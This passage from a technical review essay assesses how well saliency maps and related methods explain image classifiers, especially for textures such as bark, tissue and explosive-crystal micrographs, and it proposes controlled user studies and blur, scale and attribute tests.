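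An edge-filter map would help here too, as a stricter control. The control maps marked conspicuous areas, but gradient maps can resemble the output of an edge filter, which would trace every vein. Nobody knows whether people would have learned about the leaves just as well from an edge-filter map.

### Knowing where without knowing what

Colin and colleagues first looked at deletion scores to explain the failure on foxes, but these did not predict how useful a method was on any of the three tasks. They then proposed that a map shows where to look without showing which feature there matters. If it marks a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to the ear's width, its tip or its colour. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reaches the same conclusion, though Fel was also one of the lead researchers on the experiment.

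They tested the idea with a measure that approximates human judgements of how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes look. The scores were 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves and 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes, so they suggest that maps may stop being useful above some level of similarity. However, Integrated Gradients scored 0.41 on leaves, as high as any method on the foxes, and still helped people significantly. The comparison also covers only three pairs of classes, which differ in many other ways. The classifier's mistakes on foxes may have followed no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples.

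Still, the argument is stronger for textures than for foxes. Two patches of bark from related birches look much more alike than a fox's ear and snout, so pointing at one patch gives the viewer very little information.

Asking people what they have learned about a network can test their understanding more directly than asking them to predict its outputs. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) had 64 people predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants studied 12 similar examples and listed two or three features that they thought the network responded to, and two or three that they thought it ignored. Those who saw maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't, a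 difference of less than one photograph in 14.

The maps led people to mention highlighted features in their lists. Alqaraawi and colleagues couldn't establish whether this made people less likely to mention attributes that maps don't usually highlight. On a texture, those could include overall brightness or the spacing of the pattern, which the classifier may rely on.

### Recognising an image from its highlighted part

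Three experiments at the Dresden University of Technology compared the parts of an image chosen by people with those chosen by saliency methods. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues used 60 photographs of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). They blacked out all but 5% of each.

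They chose the visible part in four ways. Two used the areas that an earlier group of people had picked out as relevant, either by looking at them while a camera tracked their eyes or by drawing around them. The other two used Grad-CAM and XRAI, both on the same ResNet-152. XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients scores within image segments.

In the first experiment, 24 participants saw a class name and then part of an image, and had to decide whether the two matched. The wrong names could come from any of the other classes, so people could often rule out "desert" for a dark square without knowing what the square was. The second experiment, with 24 new participants, therefore took the wrong name from the same type of image, such as "wheat field" for a desert. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in the second experiment, where guessing would give 50%.

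| Visible part chosen by | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0 | 6.2 | 12.9 |
| Drawing | 4.2 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| XRAI | 7.5 | 16.2 | 19.4 |

The better method depended on the type of image. Grad-CAM often showed the foot of a lighthouse or windmill and hid the more distinctive top. XRAI tended to show areas with clear edges, such as windows and chair seats, which occur in both offices and dining rooms. In the third experiment, 32 of the participants rated the parts, and their ratings followed much the same pattern.

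The landscapes are closest to textures because large areas of them look alike. People made the most errors on them, and Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from any of the other three methods. If every piece of a wheat field shows roughly as much wheat as any other, the choice of piece should matter little. A control showing a randomly placed 5% of the image would have tested this, but the experiments did not include one.

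Müller and colleagues note that they can't say whether the maps are useful, because they had no comparison group without maps. Seeing the whole photograph would have been easier. The results show how recognisable the selected parts are, and the parts chosen without the classifier did best overall.

What people recognise can also differ greatly from what the classifier needs. The researchers gave the same blacked-out images to the network and checked whether the right class was among its top five out of 365. For landscapes, it was for 15% of the Grad-CAM parts and none of the XRAI parts. For indoor scenes, it never was, whichever way the part was chosen. Much of this may be because a photograph that is 95% black is very unlike the images the network was trained on. But the network's results on scenes and landscapes improved as more of the image became visible, which is consistent with its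 evidence being spread across the image.

### Estimating a classifier's accuracy

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared participants' ratings, their performance and mathematical scores for the same maps. The study had 168 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, although the preprint's results tables list 166. Each person saw maps from only one of three methods: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME.

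For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with maps. They estimated what percentage of that class a ResNet50 classified correctly, then predicted whether it would be right on each of six more photographs.

| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
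| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map's score inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates than LIME or Guided Backpropagation, and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. But Guided Backpropagation had the best values on four of the seven mathematical measures, including deletion and localisation, so choosing a method by those measures would have favoured one that helped people less than Grad-CAM did.

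The differences are small, and because every group saw maps, it isn't clear that any of the methods helped. A ResNet50 of this kind gets roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs right. Someone who always answered "correct" would be wrong about a quarter of the time, less often than any of the three groups, unless the study's photographs were unusually hard. Guided Backpropagation's maps can look nearly the same whether a network's weights are trained or random, yet they led to estimates only about two points worse than Grad-CAM's. Participants may have based much of their judgement on how difficult the photographs looked.

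Kares and colleagues also tested whether maps with better mathematical scores went with better estimates. Deletion and localisation scores each did for two of the three methods, but for several other measures, better scores appeared to go with worse estimates. These results need caution, because each measure had only 12 values per method, one for each class. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so an easy class that happened to have a good deletion score could produce a significant result by itself.

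One of the puzzling results may come from a reversed interpretation of the sparseness measure. The preprint treats low values as a sign of a concise map, but the software it used appears to give higher values when the score is concentrated in fewer pixels. Guided Backpropagation had both the highest sparseness and the lowest entropy, which fits that reading. If so, Guided Backpropagation did best on five measures, and its more concise maps went with better estimates on both measures of conciseness.

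### Ratings and their automatic substitute

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to predict how people would answer. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues collected about 633,000 ratings from 24 people for the PASTA dataset, described in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. The ratings cover 20 explanation methods applied to 1,000 images from four datasets. Some of these methods list concepts instead of showing a heat map.

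Annotators answered six questions. In the first four, they judged whether the explanation matched how they would explain the class themselves, whether they could trust it, whether it was easy to understand, and whether people of different backgrounds would understand it. In the last two, they judged how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the image lightly or strongly. None of the questions required them to predict anything about the classifier, and the first is close to a definition of plausibility.

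The researchers then trained a small network to predict the ratings. Its input is the class label and a numerical description of the image with the heat map laid over it. They kept the test images and the test methods out of the training data so that the test wouldn't be unfairly easy.

For the first two questions, one of the better versions of the automatic score had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the most common human rating. For the other four, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.25. A single annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.85 with the most common rating, though these figures may be too high if each annotator's own rating counted toward it. The automatic score is therefore a rough guide to average preferences across many maps, but a poor guide for a single map.

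A score that predicts human preference can't replace a test of faithfulness, however accurate it becomes. Two classifiers with the same heat map for the same image and label get the same score, even if one of them never uses the highlighted area. Kazmierczak and colleagues show the risk by using the score to guide RISE. When they optimised for predicted preference alone, the maps began to mark irrelevant zones and leave out others. In one example, the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32, while a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033.

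The score could still save time for someone who has several maps already proven faithful and wants to know which one people will find easiest to read. Even this use would need new ratings for images of bark or tissue, because the researchers warn that the score may not work for specialised subjects.

### Prostate tissue and one pathologist

Experts have knowledge that online participants lack, but researchers can rarely recruit many of them. In the preprint *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster way to explain a network that detects prostate cancer in microscope images. Occlusion took about 27 minutes per slide, and they wanted to show pathologists new maps more often.

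The study tested four saliency methods on 87 biopsies from 10 patients. Three belong to the Grad-CAM family: CAM, which weights the last layer's feature maps directly by the network's final weights; Grad-CAM++; and HiResCAM, which multiplies each feature by its own gradient at every position. The fourth is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

They measured what share of each map's score fell inside the areas that pathologists had outlined as cancer. Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM did best. They also measured the share inside the areas that occlusion marked, and called this usefulness because an earlier study had found that occlusion maps made sense to pathologists. HiResCAM agreed with occlusion consistently well.

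Agreement with occlusion is an odd standard, because all three CAM methods were more faithful than occlusion in the same study's ROAD test. A method that improves on occlusion has to differ from it somewhere, and scoring by agreement would penalize those differences.

The network applies max pooling to the whole tile, so only the position where a feature has its highest value receives that feature's gradient. When tissue contains many similar structures, HiResCAM should therefore mark only the strongest example of a pattern, while CAM marks the pattern wherever it occurs. A pathologist might well prefer to see every example marked, although only the strongest one determined the output.

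Finally, one pathologist looked at the CAM and HiResCAM maps for all 87 biopsies. The researchers withheld the occlusion maps to avoid influencing him. He judged that both methods picked out the patterns of cancer, and that CAM also picked out patterns of healthy tissue. CAM responded more to densely packed nuclei. HiResCAM responded more to single chains of nuclei and to enlarged nuclei with a halo, and he thought this produced many more false positives. Krebs and colleagues nevertheless chose HiResCAM, which cut the time for all the biopsies from 3.3 days to 2 hours.

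His comments are valuable because he names specific patterns. "Densely packed nuclei" describes a texture that a pathologist can check, and measuring the map's percentage of overlap with an outline would not have revealed it. But one expert's judgement is a weak test of the maps, and there was no control map. An expert who knows what cancer looks like may see it in any map that marks dark nuclei, including one made by an edge filter.

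### A design for textures

An experiment on bark could adapt the design that Colin and colleagues used. Participants would study photographs of two easily confused tree species alongside the classifier's output for each photograph, then predict its output for new photographs shown without maps. The new photographs should come from different trees, and the classifier should misclassify half of these photographs.

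The test needs at least four groups of people. The first sees no maps, and the second sees the maps being tested. The third sees edge-filter maps, which show how much people gain from having fine structure pointed out. The fourth sees each photograph with a map made for a different photograph, which looks just as professional but contains no information about the image beneath it. If people do better with the tested maps than with no maps, but only as well as with edge-filter maps, the tested maps probably helped them look at the texture, and they learned little about the classifier.

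The number of participants a study needs depends on the smallest benefit worth detecting. Suppose people without maps correctly predict 75% of the outputs, everyone answers 21 questions, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. Detecting a rise to 85% with 80% power takes about 35 people per group, while detecting a rise to 80% takes about 155. The groups in the leaf experiment were therefore big enough to detect only large effects.

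Researchers can't tell what people have learned from their predictions alone, so the test should also ask which parts of an image and which patterns affect the logit. The researcher could ask whether covering the left or right half of a photograph would lower the logit more, with "about the same" as a possible answer. Participants could also compare two edited copies, one with the ridges moved further apart and one with the pale spots removed, and say which edit would change the logit more. The researcher can find the right answers by running the classifier on the edited copies, provided that the edits don't add edges or blur.

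In the hundred-cell example, Integrated Gradients gives the two classifiers identical maps, so people who see only the full image and those maps can't learn how differently the classifiers respond when motifs disappear. This is why the questions about altered images matter. A fifth group could see the logits for a few partly covered images instead of the maps. If that group answers better, the logits are a more useful explanation than the maps.

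## Explaining a texture decision when location says little

Tests sometimes show that location hardly matters. Filling the whole frame lowers the logit sharply, but the order in which patches are removed does not affect how fast it falls. A correct heat map would then be a single colour, and so of little use. It is more useful to find out which property of the pattern the classifier responds to, such as the spacing of ridges or the sharpness of their edges, and at what scale.

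Answering this question requires edits that change the pattern everywhere at once. Such edits can also reveal much of the evidence that occlusion misses because of redundancy. Removing one motif leaves Classifier B's logit at 10 because the remaining motifs are enough to keep it there. But if a blur reduces all 100 motifs to 30% of their strength, Classifier A's logit falls to 3 and B's to 7.5. The edit has to be strong, since B's logit would still be 10 with every motif at 40%.

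### Blurring the crystals

Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have studied one such case in several ways, predicting the strength of a pressed explosive, TATB, from electron micrographs of its crystals. For *Predicting Compressive Strength of Consolidated Molecular Solids Using Computer Vision* (2019), Gallagher, Rever and colleagues pressed powder from 30 production batches (lots) into cylinders and crushed them to find the peak stress. They took 69,894 micrographs, each 256 micrometres wide, and labelled each with the measured strength of its lot. The prediction is a number instead of a class, but explaining it raises the same problem.

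The researchers trained a deep network on the images and trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on a numerical description of each image's texture. They predicted the strength of each lot with models trained on the other 29 lots. The average error was 10% for the network and 13% for the forest, compared with 26% for always guessing the average strength. A forest that used descriptions of local shapes instead of texture had an error of 19%.

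To check whether the forest relied on fine features, the researchers blurred the images of the lot under test and left the training images sharp. They used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness and so preserves strong edges such as crystal boundaries. The filter's width ranged from 6 to 30 pixels, or about 1.5 to 7.5 micrometres. Blurring lowered the predicted strength of three strong lots but hardly changed that of two weak ones. The largest drop came between widths of 6 and 12 pixels, so the finest features seem to matter most.

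The weak lots are a useful but incomplete control. A random forest averages values from its training data, so it can't predict less than the lowest of them, and predictions for weak lots have little room to fall. Blurred micrographs are also unlike the sharp ones in the training data. Adding fine noise to the weak lots' micrographs would be a good further test. If their predicted strength rose, the forest would be responding to any fine variation, not specifically to crystal features.

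The filter's effect also depends on a feature's contrast as well as its size. With the study's settings, a 12-pixel filter preserves about 39% of the contrast at the centre of a 3-pixel-wide pit that differs from its surroundings by 150 brightness levels, but only 8% if the difference is 20 levels. The test therefore mostly removed features that were both small and faint. An ordinary Gaussian blur would reduce the contrast of both pits by the same proportion, but it would also soften the crystal boundaries.

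Gallagher and colleagues also checked the link between fine features and strength without using either model. They defined the fineness of an image $S$ by how much the 30-pixel filter changes it. If $B$ is the blurred copy,

$$\text{fineness}(S) = \frac{\sum_i |S_i - B_i|}{\sum_i S_i}.$$

Lots with higher fineness had higher measured strength, which confirms that fine structure carries information about strength. The blur test gives evidence that the forest uses this information. Neither result shows what the fine structure is. It could be pores, rough surfaces or simply the many edges of small crystals. The blur test covered only the forest, so the deep network may rely on something else.

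### Editing one attribute at a time

A chemist can't set out to make crystals with "more fine detail" without knowing what the detail is. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) argue in *Actionable Attribution Maps for Scientific Machine Learning* that a heat map doesn't help either, because its highlighted pixels don't correspond to any concept in materials science. That paper and a longer companion paper, *Explainable Deep Learning for Uncovering Actionable Scientific Insights for Materials Discovery*, instead edit properties that scientists can name.

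Materials scientists rated each lot from 0 to 1 on crystal size, porosity, polydispersity (the spread of sizes) and facetness (how flat-faced the crystals looked). The researchers then trained a generative network to edit a micrograph to match requested ratings. They fed the edited images to a deep network that predicts strength. In a forward test, they made 11 versions of an image, raising the size rating from 0 to 1 and keeping the other ratings fixed.

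The longer paper reports this test for a strong, a medium and a weak lot. Larger crystals lowered the predicted strength in all three, and higher facetness raised it. Porosity and polydispersity had no consistent effect.

A backward test starts from a target strength $p$ and looks for the smallest change in the ratings that reaches it:

$$\min_{A'} \;\; \lambda\,\lVert p - R(G(I, A'))\rVert_2 + \lVert A - A'\rVert_1.$$

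Here $I$ is the original image, $A$ its ratings and $A'$ the new ones. $G$ is the editing network, $R$ the strength predictor and $\lambda$ the weight on reaching the target. The second term favours changing only a few ratings. Reducing crystal size was the most effective way to raise the predicted strength.

Some support for this comes from outside the model. Specialists told the researchers that grinding TATB, which makes the crystals smaller, is a common way to strengthen a weak batch. But grinding also widens the spread of sizes, so this doesn't show that smaller crystals alone add strength. A stronger test would be to make a lot with smaller crystals and otherwise similar properties, then press and crush it.

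The facetness result is much weaker. Edits that increased facetness also made the crystals smaller and their sizes more varied, and the paper concludes that the change in size probably explains part of the effect. With only 30 ratings per attribute, it is hard to edit one attribute without changing others. If lots with large crystals also tend to be darker, the editing network can learn to darken an image when it is meant to enlarge the crystals. The strength predictor was trained on the same 30 lots, so its predictions may change because of the darkening.

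Edited images can also mislead by differing from real ones in ways that people can't see. Three materials scientists had trouble telling edited micrographs from originals, but according to the paper, even reconstructing an image with its own ratings can shift the prediction slightly. The prediction for an edited image should therefore be compared with the prediction for that reconstruction. If reconstruction moves the prediction by 100 units and an edit for size moves it by 150 in the same direction, only 50 can count as an effect of size.

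The lack of a clear porosity trend seems at odds with the 2019 study, which named pores as an example of the fine features that indicate strength. The two studies used different predictors, so both results could be right. The ratings may also have been too coarse to show a trend. Gallagher and colleagues found that the texture description alone outperformed experts' ratings and laboratory measurements of size and surface area combined, and that adding these to the texture description didn't improve their forest. So the images contained useful information that the experts' vocabulary did not capture. The evidence that the useful features are fine is considerably stronger than the evidence for what those features are.

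### Matching crystals to texture words

Palmer and colleagues tried to describe micrographs with more words, which they took from the Describable Textures Dataset. They trained a ResNet-50 to predict strength, ran micrographs and texture images through it, and made a saliency map for each image. They took the network's features at the most salient position in each image and measured the distance between each micrograph's features and each texture image's features. They averaged these distances for each pair of lot and texture word, then correlated the averages with the lots' measured strengths.

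| Texture word | Correlation with strength | Texture word | Correlation with strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dotted | 0.84 | Braided | −0.91 |
| Grid | 0.83 | Stratified | −0.91 |
| Flecked | 0.81 | Wrinkled | −0.90 |
| Woven | 0.79 | Freckled | −0.88 |
| Perforated | 0.78 | Interlaced | −0.85 |

They read a positive value as a sign that stronger lots look more like that texture. They suggest that pitted surfaces give the binding agent more to grip, while long lines correspond to cracks or weak layers. The printed formula uses distance, however, so a positive value would mean that stronger lots look less like the texture. They presumably reversed the sign at some step, but anyone repeating the analysis should check.

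This method doesn't need an accurate map, because the features of an even texture are similar everywhere. A random position should give nearly the same match, which would be easy to check.

The correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because the features come from a network trained to predict strength. Suppose those features recorded only predicted strength, and the lots ranged from 1 to 3. A texture image that the network placed at 0.5 would be 0.5 from the weakest lot and 2.5 from the strongest, so its distance would correlate perfectly with strength whatever the image showed. Real features contain more information than this, but the same effect could explain why 20 of the 47 words have correlations of at least 0.70 in absolute value. Although the measured strengths are independent of the map, the match between crystals and words still depends on the network. Images of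 random noise would make a good control.

The words are also doubtful. "Flecked" and "freckled" mean nearly the same thing but have opposite signs, as do "woven" and "interlaced". Palmer and colleagues suspect that "grid" stands for the size and distribution of the crystals, which the vocabulary can't express directly. Some word is always the nearest match, even when none fits. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* grouped the same texture images using a common summary of how networks' features occur together, and the groups captured only about half of the information in the human labels. Images that are close together for a network may therefore not share a word.

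### Masks over scale and direction

A pixel mask has to keep or remove everything at a given place, so it can't keep a cloth's fine threads while removing its broad stripes. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) introduced ShearletX, which can separate them. It uses the shearlet transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of small, elongated wave patterns, each with its own position, scale and direction. The transform is reversible, so ShearletX can weaken some patterns and turn the result back into an image.

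With $T$ for the transform, $m$ for the mask, $\Phi_c$ for the class probability and $u$ for random noise, the method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\Phi_c\big(T^{-1}(m\odot Tx + (1-m)\odot u)\big)\big] - \lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1 - \lambda_2\lVert T^{-1}(m\odot Tx)\rVert_1.$$

The first term rewards a high class probability when noise replaces the removed patterns. The other two penalise the number of patterns kept and the brightness left in the image. The result is a simplified image instead of a heat map.

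Kolek and colleagues compared ShearletX with pixel masks on 500 ImageNet photographs. ShearletX kept more class probability per unit of image information retained than smooth pixel masks did, and it created few edges that were absent from the original. Unrestricted pixel masks can create many such edges, which in one case formed a barn that wasn't in the original image. ShearletX took about five times as long to run as smooth pixel masks.

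The shearlet masking method was tested mostly on photographs of objects, and the noise it uses to replace removed patterns could cause trouble on textures. This noise has the same mean and variance as the image's shearlet values. If the method matches them at each scale and direction, the noise restores roughly the amount of fine and coarse variation that a texture classifier may depend on. The mask could then remove almost everything without lowering the class probability. Replacing removed patterns with zeros on some runs would show whether this happens.

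The penalties also favour small explanations. For Classifier A, 50 motifs are enough to give a probability of 0.993, so the mask can drop half of an even texture and leave a patchy picture that wrongly suggests some locations matter more than others. A simple change would be to use one mask value for each scale and direction across the whole frame. With four scales and eight directions, this gives 32 values to plot as a chart. Nobody seems to have tested this version on texture classifiers.

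### Which textures lead to which class

Instead of editing a photograph, researchers can show a classifier pure textures and record which classes it picks. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, did this with 362,880 images of 56 texture types and classifiers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. They score the link between texture $i$ and class $j$ with the Texture Association Value:

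$$\mathrm{TAV}_{ij} = PT_{ij}\,(1-TH_i)\,PO_{ij}\,(1-OH_j).$$

$PT_{ij}$ is the share of images of texture $i$ that the classifier assigns to class $j$, and $PO_{ij}$ is the share of all images assigned to class $j$ that have texture $i$. The entropy $TH_i$ is high when texture $i$ is spread over many classes, and $OH_j$ is high when class $j$ is spread over many textures, so the score is meant to be high only when a texture and a class are linked exclusively to each other. This works if the entropies lie between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms and no scaling, a texture spread evenly over 20 classes has an entropy of about 3 and a factor of about −2, and two negative factors would produce a misleading positive score.

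Many of the strongest links between textures and object classes make sense, such as grids with window screens. The classifier assigned more than 25,000 of the texture images, about 7%, to an object class with over 96% confidence. So a texture is sometimes enough for a confident prediction. But a classifier must output one of its classes, so a bark classifier shown polka dots will still output a tree. Its confidence on such an unfamiliar image may not mean much.

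Hoak and colleagues labeled each real photograph with the texture whose row of association scores best matched the classifier's output probabilities. Ten graduate students, choosing among four textures, picked the assigned texture in 61% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Agreement exceeded 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but was only 13% for "cobwebbed". The classifier's accuracy was up to 66 percentage points higher on photographs with the most common texture for their class than on the others.

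That gap doesn't show that texture caused the errors, because the texture labels come from the classifier's own output. If the classifier mistakes a zebra for a window screen, its output resembles its response to grids, so the procedure labels the photograph "grid". The photograph then counts as both misclassified and unusual in texture, even if the mistake had another cause. Labels from people who haven't seen the output would remove this circularity.

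### Training on filtered images

The engineer Kenneth Laws developed texture energy measures, which use small filters with names such as level, edge and spot. *Automated Spike Detection in Diverse European Wheat Plants Using Textural Features* defines level as (1, 2, 1), edge as (−1, 0, 1) and spot as (−1, 2, −1). Convolving level with itself gives (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), and convolving it with edge gives (−1, −2, 0, 2, 1). Multiplying the first result, as a column, by the second, as a row, produces a five-by-five mask that smooths the image vertically and measures horizontal change.

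Researchers at Åbo Akademi and Delft used such masks to study segmentation networks, which outline lesions. In *Improving deep learning explainability by elucidating texture-based learning patterns*, Abdullah, Billah and colleagues (2026) filtered three sets of medical images with nine masks and trained six kinds of network on each version, then repeated this with contrast-enhanced images. The level-edge mask ranked among the top three in 35 of 36 comparisons. In *Explainability in Deep Learning Segmentation Models for Breast Cancer*, a smaller study of breast images by Billah, Manandhar and colleagues (2024), the same mask ranked first for all three networks.

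The table shows the overlap between the networks' outlines and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect, for two of the six networks.

| Images | DeepLabv3, original | DeepLabv3, level-edge | U-Net, original | U-Net, level-edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.870 | 0.826 | 0.621 | 0.564 |
| Skin | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.859 | 0.823 |
| Polyps | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.720 | 0.583 |

A new network can thus learn a lot from the filtered images, and DeepLabv3 lost almost no performance on skin lesions. But as with ROAR, the original network may have relied on other information. On the skin images, the features of the two DeepLabv3 networks had an average similarity of only 0.29, where 1 means identical. This score is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because two networks trained on the same images can store similar features in a different order.

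The name "texture" may mislead here as well. A level-edge mask is a smoothed edge filter, and a network needs edges to outline a lesion. The mask's weights add up to zero, so it responds where density changes but not inside an evenly white area, although Abdullah and colleagues suggest that it could describe dense regions of the breast. A more direct test for a bark classifier would be to remove each filter's component from new photographs and run the classifier on them without retraining it.

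### Choosing between a map, a scale and an attribute

The removal and fill tests are the best place to start, because they show whether location can explain much at all.

| Result | What to do next |
|---|---|
| Filling the whole frame hardly lowers the logit | Try another fill before choosing an explanation |
| Some orders of removal lower the logit much faster than others | Use a map |
| All orders do about equally well, and filling the frame lowers the logit a lot | Test by scale |
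| One scale matters, and someone can edit and measure a property at that scale | Test by attribute |

Blurring an image can test which scale of pattern a classifier depends on, without a vocabulary of texture concepts. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 4 pixels removes over 99% of the contrast of smooth stripes that repeat every 8 pixels but leaves about 73% for stripes that repeat every 32. If the logit drops sharply after this blur, the classifier probably depends on the finer pattern, and removing only the coarse variation should lower the logit much less. If either edit alone lowers the logit by as much, the classifier may need both scales, or it may be reacting to how much the edited images differ from its training images.

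Testing by attribute is worth the extra work when someone has to act on the answer, for example by changing how they make a material or photograph a tree. The edit should change the intended property by a measured amount without changing the other known properties, and it should clearly affect the classifier's output more than reconstructing the image without the edit does. The best confirmation is finding the same effect in real samples that differ in that property.

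Sometimes the scale test shows a large effect but none of the attribute edits do. If the edits worked, the list of attributes probably lacks the property that matters. It then makes sense to show an expert pairs of images with and without the important scale, ask what has disappeared, and add that property to the list.
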